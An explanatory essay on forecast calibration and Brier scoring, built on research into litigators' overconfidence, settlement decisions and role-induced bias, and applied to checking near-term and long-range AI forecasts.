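# Calibration lessons for AI risk forecasting from studies of legal outcome prediction

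## Calibration, and why court cases are a test of it

Legal outcome prediction is the practice of estimating how a court case will end. Litigators do it for their clients, professors and hobbyists do it for the United States Supreme Court, and social scientists have tried to do it by calculation since the 1940s. Each case eventually ends in a ruling, a verdict or a settlement, and anyone who wrote down a forecast can compare it with the result. People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) can check some of their predictions within months, but they have no results to compare with the ones that matter most, about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. What can they learn from people who predict court cases?

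### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. A lawyer who gives a client a 70% chance of winning and then loses has not necessarily made a mistake, and only a run of such forecasts can show an error. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single forecast can match its outcome perfectly only if it was 0% or 100%, while ten forecasts of 70% with seven successes are exactly calibrated.

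Calibration alone is not worth much. A forecaster who knows the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, can be calibrated by giving that rate as the probability for every case. But that forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A base rate can also hide large differences between cases. Stiglitz (2026) observes in *The Predictable Court* that a 50% win rate in litigation might come from cases that were all toss-ups or from a mixture of sure winners and sure losers.

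The Brier score reflects both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose four lawyers forecast the same ten cases, and the clients win six. Adams says 80% every time, scoring 0.04 for each win and 0.64 for each loss, an average of 0.28. Baker says 60% every time and averages 0.24. Baker is perfectly calibrated but gives the same forecast to clients with strong cases and clients with hopeless ones. Cole says 80% for five cases, of which the clients win four, and 40% for the other five, of which they win two. Cole is also calibrated, but separates the better cases from the worse and averages 0.20. Dunn sorts the cases as Cole does but says 100% for the better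 five and 0% for the rest. Dunn's three misses score a full point each, for an average of 0.30. That is the worst of the four, even though Dunn picked the right winner in seven cases and Adams in only six.

There is an exact account of these differences. Take all the cases to which a forecaster gave the same probability p, and let q be the share that the clients won. The average squared gap in that group comes to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries the algebra through for all the groups together, with this result:

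Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average of (p − q)² across the groups, weighted by their size. Discrimination is the weighted average of (q − b)², where b is the overall win rate, so it grows as the groups' win rates move apart. These two terms are called "reliability" and "resolution" in the technical literature. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the cases, so here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every forecaster.

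| Lawyer | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 80% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Baker | 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cole | 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Dunn | 100% for five, 0% for five | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Dunn's forecasts are easier to fix than Baker's. A colleague who knew Dunn's record could read "certain" as 80% and "hopeless" as 40% and have forecasts as good as Cole's. Nobody can do the same for Baker, because Baker's forecasts contain no information about which cases are strong.

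The Brier score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by stating probabilities they didn't believe. Someone who believes the chance is p but states s can expect a score of (s − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when s equals p. A forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, Brier wrote, "fooling nobody but himself". In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who said 30% every time. (Brier summed the errors for rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.) The constant forecast is the benchmark because it takes no skill in telling one day from another. Brier also compared stated and observed frequencies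 in a longer series of 85 forecasts. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

Ten cases can illustrate calibration but are too few to test it well. If each of Adams's cases had an 80% chance of success, and the cases were independent, the clients would win six or fewer about 12% of the time. With a hundred such cases, the chance of 60 or fewer wins would be less than 1 in 10,000, so bad luck would be a much less plausible explanation.

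Researchers who test computer models often also report the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, typically ten (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and find the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Adams has an expected calibration error of 0.20 and Dunn has one of 0.30. Baker and Cole both have zero, so the measure doesn't capture what makes Cole the better forecaster. It also depends on where the bins begin and end. Lane notes that a tiny change in one forecast can move it into another bin and make the total jump. The figure can also be very noisy with small samples.

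### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme, or more favourable to oneself, than the results justify. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three forms of it. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance or chances, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, like a student who expects the best mark in the class when half the class beats her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, whether or not they are flattering. Psychologists usually test for it by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

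A litigator could make any of these errors. She might expect to win more cases than she does, think herself better than the opposing lawyer, or give too narrow a range for the damages a jury will award. But researchers who study litigators generally ask for one probability per case, and Moore and Healy argue that this kind of format cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. If a lawyer says 90% and wins 70% of such cases, the same gap could come from overrating her own advocacy or from being too sure of her reading of the evidence.

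People can also overestimate their performance without being vain. Moore and Healy model a student who has only a rough impression of how a quiz went and sensibly guesses a score between that impression and what she expected beforehand. Her guess tends to be too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. They find the same pattern in earlier research, where people overestimate themselves on difficult tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones. People also overestimate rare dangers, such as the risk of dying in the coming year. So overconfidence on one type of question is weak evidence about the size of the error on another type, and perhaps even about its direction.

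### What courts provide

In a civil case a plaintiff sues a defendant, usually for money. In a criminal case a prosecutor brings charges against the defendant. Either kind can end without a trial. Civil parties can agree on a settlement, and a criminal defendant can take a plea bargain, pleading guilty in exchange for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence. After a trial the loser can often appeal to a higher court, which affirms the decision (lets it stand) or reverses it. The nine justices of the Supreme Court, the highest American court, work in yearly terms that begin in October. "October Term 2024" means the cases they heard from autumn 2024 and decided by the following summer.

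Lawyers forecast outcomes to help clients make decisions, such as whether to settle or go to trial. Suppose a defendant offers $50,000 to settle, and the plaintiff would receive $100,000 by winning at trial but would spend $20,000 on the trial, win or lose. At Baker's 60%, the trial is worth $40,000 on average, so the plaintiff should take the offer. At Adams's 80%, it is worth $60,000, so the plaintiff should refuse. For someone deciding whether to accept a plea bargain or risk conviction for a much more serious offence, an error of that size could mean years in prison. Osbeck, writing in the *Penn State Law Review*, nonetheless calls outcome prediction very imprecise, which he attributes to lawyers' reliance on legal analysis, experience, and patchy data such as published reports of jury verdicts.

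*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey of Dutch criminal lawyers in which 90% said they predicted the outcomes of some or all of their cases. The researchers themselves followed 481 American lawyers, each with a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, and found them overconfident overall.

Few other fields are as useful as law for testing expert judgement. There are many cases, the courts publish their decisions, and the forecasters are professionals whose income and reputation depend on judging cases well. The Supreme Court alone now decides between fifty and sixty argued cases a term. Stiglitz counts about a thousand decisions and nine thousand individual votes in the terms since 2010, enough to compare law professors, amateur crowds and algorithms on the same questions.

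Many cases never reach a verdict, though, and those that do are not a random sample, because parties to a lopsided dispute have good reason to settle. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues followed cases that were all heading for trial when the lawyers made their forecasts, but 59% ended in a settlement and only 31% in a trial. The researchers had asked each lawyer in advance for a minimum goal and the probability of reaching it, so they could score settlements as well as verdicts.

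The Supreme Court's cases are unusual for another reason: the justices choose which appeals to hear, and they tend to pick those they suspect the lower court got wrong. Stiglitz reports that in October Term 2024, anyone who predicted "reverse" every time would have been right in 73% of cases, without knowing anything about them. A Brier score helps to reveal this lack of expertise if it is compared with the right benchmark. Predicting reversal with complete certainty in every case would have scored 0.27, and predicting a 73% chance of reversal in every case would have scored about 0.20, so a forecaster with real insight into that term had to score below 0.20.

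### Three kinds of AI forecast

AI forecasts vary in how soon they can be scored, and some may never be. Those most like court cases are near-term capability questions, about how well AI systems will do on a particular test by a particular date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a typical one. It uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human expert time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel how long the time horizon would be at 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) said 3.5. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey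 opened, and before the survey closed METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Resolved questions like this accumulate over time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was a score of 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. One accurate forecast, like one verdict, is little evidence of calibration, but over many questions the outcome should be above a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. The weak point of this test is measurement. In November 2026, METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that the capabilities in question were getting harder to measure.

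The same panel also forecast a more distant milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, those answers imply a probability of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These forecasts can be tested, but only over many years, and one milestone yields only one outcome, however many people forecast it, whereas the 481 lawyers had 481 cases.

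Probabilities of catastrophe are the hardest to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of an AI-caused disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. Only one of those conditions can occur, so at least one of the two forecasts can never be checked. Even a century without a catastrophe would barely distinguish between them, because a forecast of 2% would score 0.0004 and a forecast of 10% would score 0.01, where 0 is perfect. At the usual 5% significance level, it would take 29 independent centuries without a catastrophe to reject a risk of 10% per century.

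The same people often answer both the checkable and the uncheckable questions. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament's questions about catastrophe by the end of the century are still open.

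## How lawyers' forecasts of their own cases compare with the results

Litigators are overconfident about their own cases, though the average error is fairly small. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues followed 481 American lawyers, who gave themselves a 64% chance of success on average, and about 57% succeeded. The most confident lawyers made much larger errors, and overall the forecasts barely distinguished cases that went well from those that went badly.

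### The forecasts of 481 litigators

The researchers recruited lawyers in 44 states, some in person at training seminars and others by telephone. Each lawyer chose one of their own upcoming cases and gave it a code name to protect the client's confidentiality. The lawyers then stated the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the probability of getting at least that. In civil cases the minimum was usually about money, and for a defence lawyer it could be a verdict that the client owed nothing. About half the criminal lawyers wanted a conviction on the original charges, and a quarter wanted an acquittal.

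After each case ended, an interviewer phoned the lawyer to ask how it had come out, and the researchers compared the answer with the original goal. The result was worse than the goal in 44% of cases, matched it in 32% and was better in 24%. The researchers also sorted the lawyers into six bands by the probability they had stated. (The rates marked "about" are calculations from the paper's significance tests.)

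| Stated probability of success | Lawyers | Share who met their goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% | 65 | 48% |
| 46–55% | 97 | about 50% |
| 56–65% | 65 | about 53% |
| 66–75% | 119 | about 60% |
| 76–85% | 80 | about 57% |
| 86–100% | 55 | 70% |

Lawyers in the lowest band were too pessimistic. They gave themselves a 27% chance on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Those who gave themselves a chance between 46% and 65% were roughly calibrated. In all three bands above 65%, which include more than half of the lawyers, they succeeded significantly less often than they forecast.

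The 70% figure for the top band comes from Rico (2010), *Does your attorney wear rose-colored glasses?*, a press release from the University of California, Irvine. Rico also wrote that lawyers who put their chances above 65% were less likely to reach their goals than their less confident colleagues. The paper's own results show the opposite, with roughly 60% of the more confident lawyers succeeding, compared with 50% of the rest.

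The lawyers' confidence contained some information about the results, but not much. Between the lowest band and the highest, the average forecast rose from 27% to over 90%, while the success rate rose by only 22 percentage points. In the Brier formula, miscalibration was about 0.025, discrimination about 0.005 and uncertainty about 0.245, which gives a score of roughly 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. This difference could be due to chance, but clients who accepted these forecasts as stated would have been no better informed than clients who assumed even odds.

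A client who knew about this pattern could correct for it, as Dunn's colleague could, by reading a lawyer's "80%" or "90%" as about 60% or 70%. But nearly all the corrected forecasts would fall between 48% and 70%, so they would rarely identify a case as very strong or very weak. The correction also applies only to lawyers as a group. Each lawyer forecast just one case, so we can't tell from the study whether most litigators are slightly overconfident or a minority are very overconfident.

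Loftus and Wagenaar found the same tendency in 1988 among 182 lawyers who mostly defended criminal or civil cases. These lawyers also named a minimum goal and their chances of reaching it, and they too were most overconfident when they were most sure of winning. But the lawyers reported the verdicts themselves, some only after a reminder, so the results may be incomplete. Loftus and Wagenaar also asked 84 criminal defence lawyers to guess what such a study would find, and just under half expected overconfidence.

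### Which lawyers were overconfident

All four groups of lawyers in the 2010 study overestimated their chances, but by very different amounts.

| Lawyers for | Cases | Average forecast | Met their goal | Later said they had met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 182 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Civil defendants | 155 | 65.1% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| The prosecution | 79 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 77.2% |
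| Criminal defendants | 65 | 50.1% | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| All | 481 | 64.3% | 57.0% | 66.2% |

Only civil plaintiffs' lawyers had a gap between forecasts and results, at 13.5 points, that is clearly too large to be due to chance in a group of that size. Lawyers for civil defendants were just as confident, and their forecasts nearly matched their results. Criminal defence lawyers expected to do much worse than everyone else and did, so lawyers apparently know something about the base rate for their kind of work.

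American plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a contingency fee, receiving a share of whatever the client wins and nothing if the client loses. This gives them a financial reason to forecast carefully, but an unpublished 1998 manuscript by three of the same researchers, cited in *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008), suggests that they don't. Lawyers on contingency fees were as confident as other lawyers but won only 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. The manuscript also described the lawyers' predictions as "hardly above chance".

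Women and men were equally confident, but 64% of the women met their goals, compared with 55% of the men. Women who put their chance of success at 66–75% were well calibrated, with a success rate of 72%, whereas men in that range were overconfident. Above 75%, both groups were overconfident. The sample included only 99 women, and the overall difference in success rates was not statistically significant. The difference is suggestive mainly because Malsch also found better calibration among women in a 1990 study of Dutch criminal lawyers.

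The researchers had expected confidence to rise as the trial approached, but lawyers' stated probabilities barely correlated with the number of months left before trial (r = 0.04). They note that a range of 6 to 12 months may be too narrow to reveal an effect.

### Experience and feedback

Lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Those with ten years or less gave themselves a 65% chance of success on average, and 57% succeeded. Those with more than ten years gave themselves a 63% chance, and 55% succeeded. Among lawyers who put their chances above 80%, the two groups were about equally overconfident.

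Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest several reasons. Senior lawyers may take on harder cases, which would cancel out any gain in skill. Lawyers also need to appear confident to attract and keep clients, and that habit may carry over into their private estimates. They may also get the wrong kind of feedback, because a verdict depends on many things besides the quality of the forecast, and a lawyer who never wrote down a probability has nothing to compare the verdict with.

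When the interviewers phoned, they did not remind the lawyers of their original goals, and some lawyers claimed to have reached goals they had missed. By the lawyers' own account, 66% had succeeded, almost exactly the rate they had forecast. A law firm that checked its litigators' forecasts by asking them how their cases had gone, rather than by using a written record, would therefore find no overconfidence. Criminal defence lawyers overstated their success the most, remembering a success rate of 60% when the actual rate was 44%.

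Two thirds of the lawyers who missed their goals were pleased with the result. Some may have had good reason to be, if damaging evidence had come out after they set those goals. But someone who lowers a goal after seeing new evidence will not learn that the first forecast was too high.

If feedback is the problem, lawyers who handle many similar cases should be better calibrated than generalists. Malsch found that they were, measuring specialisation by the number of cases of a given kind that a lawyer handled each year. Years in practice did not help her lawyers either. The Dutch forecasts were also more informative than the American ones, at least in that confident lawyers were more likely to succeed. In the Netherlands' inquisitorial system, judges lead the inquiry into the facts, which may make outcomes easier to foresee than in a contest between two advocates. With one study from each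 country, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the courts or the lawyers.

Specialist knowledge doesn't always help. Blaufus, Bob and colleagues (2016), in *How Will the Court Decide?*, asked German tax advisers, tax officials and laypeople to predict five real decisions of the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court. Although the professionals had no client to please, they got only 2.39 right on average, compared with 2.49 for the laypeople. Guessing would produce about 2.5 if each case had two possible winners. The more expert professionals did no better than the others. Five cases are a small sample, however, and these may have been unusually hard to predict.

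Goodman-Delahunty et al. recommend that law firms ask colleagues with no stake in a case to review its prospects. They suspect that senior partners, who seldom receive such reviews, are among the most overconfident. They also cite a programme in northern California in which a neutral evaluator assessed cases early. Participating lawyers reported changing their minds about the merits, but it is unknown whether their new estimates were more accurate. The study directly tested one remedy, asking some of the lawyers for reasons they might fail before they gave a probability, but this did not reduce their overconfidence.

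### Rejected settlement offers

Another way to judge lawyers' advice is to look at the settlement offers their clients turned down. Kiser and colleagues collected 2,054 civil cases in California, reported between November 2002 and December 2005, that went to a judge, jury or arbitrator after negotiations failed. They compared each award with the last proposal from each side. They counted a "decision error" by the plaintiff if the award was no higher than the defendant's final offer, and by the defendant if it was at least as high as the plaintiff's final demand. Suppose a plaintiff demands $200,000 and the defendant offers $50,000. An award of $30,000 is a plaintiff's error, $250,000 is a defendant's error, and $100,000 is neither.

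Plaintiffs erred in 61% of the cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants erred in only 24%, but their errors cost about $1.1 million on average. Three earlier studies of Californian cases had produced similar rates, 56% to 65% for plaintiffs and 23% to 26% for defendants. The rates depended heavily on the type of case. Plaintiffs erred in 81% of medical malpractice cases, where they rarely won anything, and in 44% of contract cases.

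A high rate of bad results does not prove that plaintiffs' lawyers misjudge most of their cases, because a lawyer can forecast accurately and still lose. For example, ten plaintiffs might each have a 40% chance of winning $200,000, and lawyers who correctly tell them so. Each has an offer of $50,000, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. A trial is worth $60,000 on average after costs, so all ten should refuse the offer. On average, six of them would then lose, and Kiser and colleagues would record an error rate of 60%, almost exactly what they found. Yet together the ten plaintiffs would have $600,000 after costs, compared with $500,000 if they had all accepted.

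The real cases follow a somewhat similar pattern. Across the whole sample, the average award was about $536,000, the average final offer $112,000 and the average final demand $667,000. As a group, then, plaintiffs received far more than defendants had offered, despite "erring" in 61% of cases, and defendants paid less than plaintiffs had demanded. These averages leave out legal costs, and a small number of enormous awards probably account for much of the total. The error rates can't establish that the lawyers forecast badly, though the averages don't show that they forecast well.

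Money is not always the only consideration either. Frenkel and Stark (2015), in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, note that litigants may refuse a good offer to vindicate a principle, impose costs on an opponent, or seek publicity. Trueman reports that some lawyers whose decisions were "bad" by the financial measure would try the same cases again. But if lawyers' own accounts are reliable, non-financial motives can't explain most of the errors. In an earlier study that Kiser and colleagues cite, only 3 of 735 lawyers mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason for going to trial.

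The Californian data are more useful for comparing lawyers, because these objections apply to all the lawyers. The final statistical models dropped the lawyers' experience, gender and law school rank and kept only features of the case, such as its type and whether a jury decided it. That fits the finding that years of practice don't improve calibration.

Plaintiffs erred less often, in 48.5% of cases, when their lawyers also worked as mediators, who help the two sides of a dispute reach an agreement. Regularly seeing disputes from both sides may have helped these lawyers. But the figure comes from a separate sample that covers a longer period, from 1985 to 2006, and lawyers who choose to become mediators may already have been more even-handed than their colleagues.

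### Which cases get counted

The 481 lawyers and their cases were not random samples of litigators and disputes. Of the 859 lawyers who gave a forecast, 378 dropped out, mostly because courts had postponed their trials beyond the study period. If those cases went better than the others, the true overconfidence is smaller than it appears, but they would have had to go much better to eliminate it. Assuming the missing lawyers were as confident as the rest, about 74% of them would have had to meet their goals to bring the overall success rate up to the average forecast.

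Letting the lawyers pick their own cases is a more awkward problem. A lawyer with several trials coming up might well choose the one that looks most promising, and that case is more likely than the others to be one the lawyer has overestimated. Lawyers with no general tendency to optimism could then appear overconfident because of the cases they chose.

The lawyers also had some control over whether they met their goals. Of the cases, 59% settled, and some clients may have accepted less than their lawyer's minimum because they needed the money soon or could not face a trial. The forecast was then wrong, even if the lawyer had correctly judged what a jury would have done. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues contrast lawyers with meteorologists, who can't influence the weather and have less reason to want a particular outcome. They think lawyers may overestimate their own influence on a case and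 neglect factors they can't control, such as an unpredictable jury.

Settlement affects the evidence in another way too, because it determines which cases ever reach a court. The classic analysis is by Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They assumed that a dispute goes to trial only when the two sides disagree enough about the likely result to outweigh the savings from settling. In symbols, this happens when

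Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

Here Pp is the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff will win, and Pd is the defendant's estimate of the same probability. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake.

This rule can create the appearance of overconfidence. Suppose that in every dispute each side has a 50% chance of winning, but neither side knows this. Each makes its own estimate, which is equally likely to be 35%, 50% or 65%. These estimates average 50%, so they are unbiased. The damages are $100,000, and settling would save the two sides a combined $14,000.

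If both sides think they have a 50% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to win $50,000 on average and the defendant expects to pay $50,000. Both gain by settling because they avoid the cost of a trial. If the plaintiff's estimate is 65% and the defendant's is 50%, the plaintiff expects $65,000 but the defendant still expects to pay only $50,000. The $15,000 gap is more than they would save by settling, so no settlement can satisfy both. In general, they go to trial only if their estimates of their own chances add up to at least 115%.

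Of the nine equally likely combinations of estimates, only three add up to that much: 65% and 50%, 50% and 65%, and 65% and 65%. The average estimate in those three is 60%, but each side still wins half the time. Someone who studied only the trials would therefore find that lawyers expected to win 60% of their cases and won 50%. Selection alone produces this ten-point gap, since no lawyer in the example tends to favour their own side.

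The example also shows that forecasts can be unbiased on average without being calibrated. Even if every dispute went to trial, the lawyers who said 65% would win only half the time, and so would those who said 35%. Random errors make forecasts too extreme in both directions. In the six bands of the 2010 study, pessimists similarly did better than they expected and optimists did worse. Lawyers could plausibly make such errors. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* presents a model in which lawyers give widely different probabilities for the same case simply because they have limited knowledge of the legal standard the court will apply. An experiment with 215 law students largely confirmed the model's predictions.

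Priest and Klein's own model is more complicated than the example. Each case has a definite strength, and the plaintiff wins if it is above a certain threshold, but the two sides estimate that strength with some error. When a case is near the threshold, a small disagreement about its strength leads to a large disagreement about who will win. Klerman and Lee illustrate this in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If one side places a case exactly on the threshold and the other places it one standard deviation lower, they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower than that, the chances are 2.2% and 0.1%, so the two sides almost agree. Cases near the threshold are therefore the most likely to go to trial. As the estimates become more accurate, only the the closest cases are tried, and plaintiffs win about half of them.

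Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find win rates other than the 50% Priest and Klein predicted, although few of those studies meet the conditions under which they expected the prediction to hold. In the Californian sample, plaintiffs won something in 63% of contract cases and under 20% of malpractice cases.

The more basic idea, that trials are not a random sample of disputes, has much better support. In one study, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones, and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims judged to involve an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Klerman tested the idea on private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, where judges stopped honouring settlements and began to take jury verdicts in settled cases too. The rates of guilty verdicts in settled and unsettled cases differed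 by more than a factor of two. Contingency-fee cases in New York City are one notable exception, as the average settlement there was almost equal to the average value of going to trial.

Selection probably explains less of the lawyers' overconfidence in the 2010 study than it would in a study of verdicts alone, because the researchers recorded forecasts in advance and counted settlements as well as trials. But they included only cases that the lawyers expected to go to trial, and many disputes in which the two sides broadly agreed would have settled before that point.

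In the example above, both sides overestimate their chances equally, whereas in the study civil plaintiffs' lawyers were off by 13.5 points and civil defendants' lawyers by only 2.5. This difference could reflect optimism among the plaintiffs' lawyers, but it could also arise because defendants often know more than plaintiffs about what happened. If defendants who know they are at fault tend to settle early, the remaining plaintiffs will have weaker cases than they realise and will lose more often than they expect.

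The two sides' forecasts also can't simply be added together, as they can in the example, because a settlement can satisfy both sides' minimum goals. The civil lawyers' average forecasts sum to 130%, but their success rates sum to 114%, rather than the 100% expected if only one side could win. To rule out selection, researchers have to give both sides the same case and randomly assign lawyers to sides.

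## Experiments on what taking a side does to prediction

Random assignment lets researchers detect bias in forecasts without knowing the right answer. Suppose they give a hundred people the same case file and toss a coin to decide whether each person will represent the plaintiff or the defendant. Apart from their roles, the two groups differ only by chance. If the first group puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 60% on average and the second puts it at 45%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the roles must have caused it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, points out that there is only one true probability, even if no one can know it, so two groups that give different answers can't both be right. Researchers call this shift towards the side that someone represents role-induced bias.

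The design avoids the main problems with studies of real cases. Participants can't pick their most promising case or the side they already agree with. Settlements don't remove cases from the sample, because everyone makes a forecast before any negotiation. Random errors that favour neither side cancel out, so they can't create a systematic gap between the two groups.

### A motorcycle accident in Texas

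The best-known experiments of this kind use the file of a real lawsuit, which Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock gave to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students in 1993. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the facts. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after the driver's car hit him from behind at a junction with poor sight lines. No witness saw the collision. The driver admitted to drinking earlier that day, but the evidence on whether he was still impaired was mixed. The motorcyclist may have been careless too, and under Texas law he would receive nothing if he was more to blame than the driver. The researchers chose an ambiguous case because they thought it was more likely to produce bias than a simple one.

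Each student played the motorcyclist or the driver and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a dollar. The students also said what settlement they would consider fair, then paired off to negotiate a settlement. If a pair failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

On average, the plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were $14,527 higher than the defendants', a gap of almost half the actual award. The settlement they considered fair was also $17,709 higher on average. The further apart a pair's guesses were, the longer the pair took to settle and the more likely they were not to settle at all.

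That last finding does not prove that bias prevents settlements, because stubborn people might both exaggerate their claims and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same four researchers, tested for this by varying when pairs learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the file. Others read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement before learning their roles. By the time they negotiated, all the pairs had the same information and the same financial incentives.

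*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) summarises the results. Among the pairs who learned their roles first, plaintiffs and defendants differed significantly about both the award and a fair settlement. These differences were larger than in the other group, and the pairs also took longer to settle and more often failed to settle. According to the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the hypothesis was that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

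The effect on settlements has not replicated very well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment with participants at computers. Pairs who learned their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. When they analyzed the old and new data together, a model with no effect was more credible. They still called the replication a success, which seems generous.

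The size of the bias in predictions varies widely too. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the file to business students and found a gap of $21,783 between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions among the 26 pairs who received no help in reducing it. Stark and Milyavsky found a much smaller gap in a larger sample of 468 students at twelve American law schools. They raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, so the award became $45,840. Among students who received no help, the plaintiff's side predicted $8,172 more than the defendant's side, a gap that could well be due to chance (p = 0.07). As a share of the award, the three gaps are 48%, 71% and 18%.

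Stark and Milyavsky changed several things at once, so it is hard to say why their gap was so small. Their students acted as lawyers rather than as the parties, worked online without supervision, and could win up to $100 for an accurate guess. The students disagreed about fairness as much as those in 1993 had, with a gap of $16,351. So people can apparently be strongly partisan about what a court should do and much less so about what it will do. Forecasters who want to avoid role-induced bias should at least be clear about which question they are answering.

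### Forty minutes as an advocate

Most of the students in the motorcycle experiments played people who stood to gain or lose money. Lawyers argue for someone else, usually about the law as well as the facts, and have years of training in seeing how a case could go either way. That training might protect them against the bias.

Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, looked for it in moot courts, competitions in which law students argue a mock appeal. They surveyed students at four American law schools after the contests, which had assigned sides more or less at random. The students overwhelmingly thought that the merits favoured the side they had argued for. The more overconfident students also received lower marks for their advocacy from their legal writing instructors, so there is no sign that believing in a case makes people argue it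 better. (The correlation doesn't show that overconfidence made them argue worse, as weaker students may simply be worse at judging cases.)

These students had typically spent over 30 hours on their case over several weeks, but lawyers often have to give a client a first estimate much sooner. Spamann therefore used a classroom exercise to test how quickly the bias appears. It ran between 2016 and 2019 with 391 students on a company law course at two leading American law schools.

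The exercise was a mock Supreme Court hearing of *United States v. Newman*, a case about insider trading (trading shares on confidential information). A jury had convicted two hedge fund managers who received company secrets through a chain of other people, and an appeals court had overturned the convictions. Students worked in groups of three. One argued for the petitioner, the government, which was asking the Supreme Court to reverse the appeals court's decision. Another argued for the respondent, Newman, and the third played a justice. In five of the six semesters, students received their roles in class, had 15 to 30 minutes to read a summary of about 1,200 words, and then argued for 10 minutes. Immediately afterwards, they filled in an anonymous survey that asked who would win and how certain they were, on a scale from 50% to 100%.

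Fifty percent of the students who had argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the respondent and 40% of those who had played justices. The 30-point gap between the two sides is far too large to be due to chance. It was in the same direction every semester and similar in size in all the subgroups that Spamann compared.

| Students | Gap between the two sides (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
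|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 19 to 41 |
| Received roles five days before | 29 | 3 to 55 |
| Received roles in class, no reminder | 31 | 18 to 44 |
| Received roles in class, with reminder | 26 | 0 to 52 |
| Women | 26 | 11 to 41 |
| Men, and students who did not give their gender | 35 | 19 to 51 |

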